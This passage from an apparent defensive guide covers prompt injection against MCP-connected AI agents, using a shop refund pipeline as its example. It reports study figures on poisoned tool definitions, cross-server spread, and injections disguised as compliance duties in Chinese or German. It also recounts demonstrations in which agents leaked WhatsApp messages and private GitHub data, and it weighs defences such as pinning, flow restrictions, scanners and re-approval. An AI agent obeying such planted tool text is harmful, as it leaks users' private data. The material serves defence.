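| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Injection through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The overall rate doubled, but the reason is unclear. The model receives only the definitions and results that the host extracts from the protocol's messages. If these were identical in both conditions, as Maloyan and Namiot intended, the protocol should have made little difference to the first two attacks. The cause may be how their software presented the text, which another host might do differently. The gap for attacks that spread between servers is also puzzling, because tools that an application calls directly share a context window too.

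The study tested an early version of the protocol. The current one deprecates sampling, so the 67.2% says little about new systems.

MCP seems to raise the risk indirectly, by making it easy to connect many servers written by strangers. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, attacks from one hostile server succeeded in 47.8% of cases when it was the only server connected, and in 78.3% when the agent had four other servers connected. With direct calls, the shop's own developers write the tool descriptions, so a poisoned or secretly changed definition is much less likely. Injection through results can happen without MCP, and the attack that Forever Security found started with a text file.

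### Vetting servers and pinning versions

Public registries offer little protection against hostile servers. OX Security submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 registries, and 9 accepted it. Maloyan and Namiot also surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told users to run the software straight from a GitHub address, with no step to check that it was the intended version.

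Somebody should also read the tool definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a simple program that checked them for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless definitions. The program missed prompt injections that looked like company policy, used another language or were placed outside the tool's description. Instructions in Chinese or German that were presented as a compliance duty were among the most effective attacks and succeeded 66% of the time.

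A company with 300 tools could expect about 22 false alarms at that rate, few enough for a person to check. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool by name. Good descriptions often do this, as when `refund_card_payment` refers to `find_payment`, so the shop shouldn't reject flagged tools automatically.

Pinning means installing one exact version and refusing others until somebody has checked them. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Only people who installed or updated the extension there during those hours were at risk. The extension is not an MCP server, but someone could tamper with a server package in the same way.

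Copies from Anthropic's own channels were clean, so a version number alone may not reveal tampering. The shop should also store a hash, a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, and check the file against it before installing.

Waiting a few days before each update would have avoided the tampered extension but also delayed the fix for the WhatsApp server. A sensible rule is to delay ordinary updates but check the source of security fixes and install them quickly. Pinning doesn't work for remote servers, because their operators can change the code at any time.

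### Isolating servers and agents

A local server runs with the user's permissions unless someone restricts it. A flawed or malicious server can do much less damage in a sandbox with access to one folder and no stored passwords. OX Security therefore recommends a sandbox and advises against giving any server full disk access.

A sandbox around the server doesn't stop a prompt injection. In the first WhatsApp demonstration, the hostile server only had to supply a description, and the agent then sent the data through the trusted server. A network filter that allows only approved addresses would also have failed, because the stolen data left through WhatsApp and GitHub, which the user had approved.

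Restricting what the agent itself can do works better. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, attacks succeeded least often against the framework AG2 (4.6%), because it seldom completed the outgoing calls specified in the poisoned definitions. This behaviour was not designed as a defence, and the models still tried to make the calls. The researchers did not measure how well agents completed their tasks without an attack, so AG2 may block some legitimate calls too.

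### Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive tools

Maloyan and Namiot measured what happens when a host restricts the flow of data between servers.

| Rule | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each flow between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

A complete ban stopped most attacks but also blocked about a third of the useful work. Asking the user is a compromise, although its measured benefit assumes that people read the questions carefully. Telling the model in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) never to pass data between servers without permission lowered the attack success rate only to 47.2%.

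Maloyan and Namiot also propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP in which servers prove their identity with signed certificates. They report that it reduces the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. For attacks between servers, the success rate is 8.7%, the same as under a complete ban on flows between servers, although AttestMCP normally lets users approve such flows. The reported protection may therefore come with the lower completion rate. A certificate shows only who runs a server, so a server with a valid certificate can still return hostile text.

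Rules that fit the task interfere less with useful work than a general ban does. After the GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs proposed that an agent should work with only one repository per session. An agent that reads issues in a public repository then can't open a private one in the same session. The rule would hinder a task that involves two repositories, but most bug reports concern only one.

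The shop's separate agents for letters and refunds apply the same idea, but the split works only if the letter agent can't pass free text to the refund agent. The host should accept only an order number in the right format and one of a few fixed complaint types. A hostile letter can still get the wrong order number or complaint type through, but it can't carry instructions to the refund agent.

The second agent may also receive text from strangers in the delivery notes customers type into an order and in messages from the carrier's claims agent. The order server should leave out the notes when the refund agent doesn't need them, and the host can reduce the carrier's answer to a status and an amount.

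### Checking results and outgoing data

A host can have a second model check text before the agent reads it. Birhan and colleagues tested such a scanner on eight types of attack with four models. The scanner checked the user's request, each tool definition when the host first loaded it, and each tool result before it reached the agent. Attack success fell by 48.8% compared with no scanning, so about half of the attacks that would have worked still did.

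The scanner checked a result only after the tool had run, so it couldn't undo a payment or a deletion. It didn't recheck a definition after a change, and if the scanner failed, the text went through unchecked. A refund system would be safer if it stopped the case when the scanner failed.

The host can also check what the agent sends out. GitHub (2025) added a check to its MCP server that looks for passwords, keys and similar secrets in calls involving public repositories. This closes a common route for stolen credentials, but it would not have stopped the leak in the GitHub demonstration, which exposed a salary and a plan to move abroad, because the check doesn't look for that kind of information.

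Checks against known facts are more reliable than searches for suspicious text. The shop's host can require that every reply goes to the email address on the order, and that any attached invoice belongs to the same customer. A similar check of the recipient would have caught the WhatsApp attack, in which the message went to a number the user had not chosen. These rules work even when the agent has been completely deceived, because the host's code applies them to the finished call.

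A permitted call can still leak information. If the agent is allowed to write free text to a customer, a hostile letter could make it include details from another case. The drafting agent in the shop's pipeline can't reach any server and receives only the facts of the open case, so it has no details from other cases to leak.

### Renewing approval after a change

The WhatsApp demonstration worked partly because the host showed the user only the first version of a tool. The shop's rule of comparing each definition with a saved copy would prevent this. The comparison should cover the input schema and annotations as well as the description, because a prompt injection can appear in any text the model reads.

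Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks they examined made this comparison. They recommend it but did not measure how many attacks it stops. In principle it catches every changed definition, whatever the wording, which no scanner is certain to do. It can't help if the first definition was poisoned or the attack arrives in a tool's result.

The host should compare definitions every time it fetches a tool list, before any new text reaches the model. A host that checks them only at installation would have missed the WhatsApp attack, which began when the server started for the second time.

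When the host shows a person the old and new definitions, it should wrap long lines and mark invisible characters so that no text stays hidden. Until somebody approves the change, the shop can keep the tool switched off and have staff handle refunds by hand. Using the old definition with the new server would be riskier, because the tool's behaviour may have changed along with its description.
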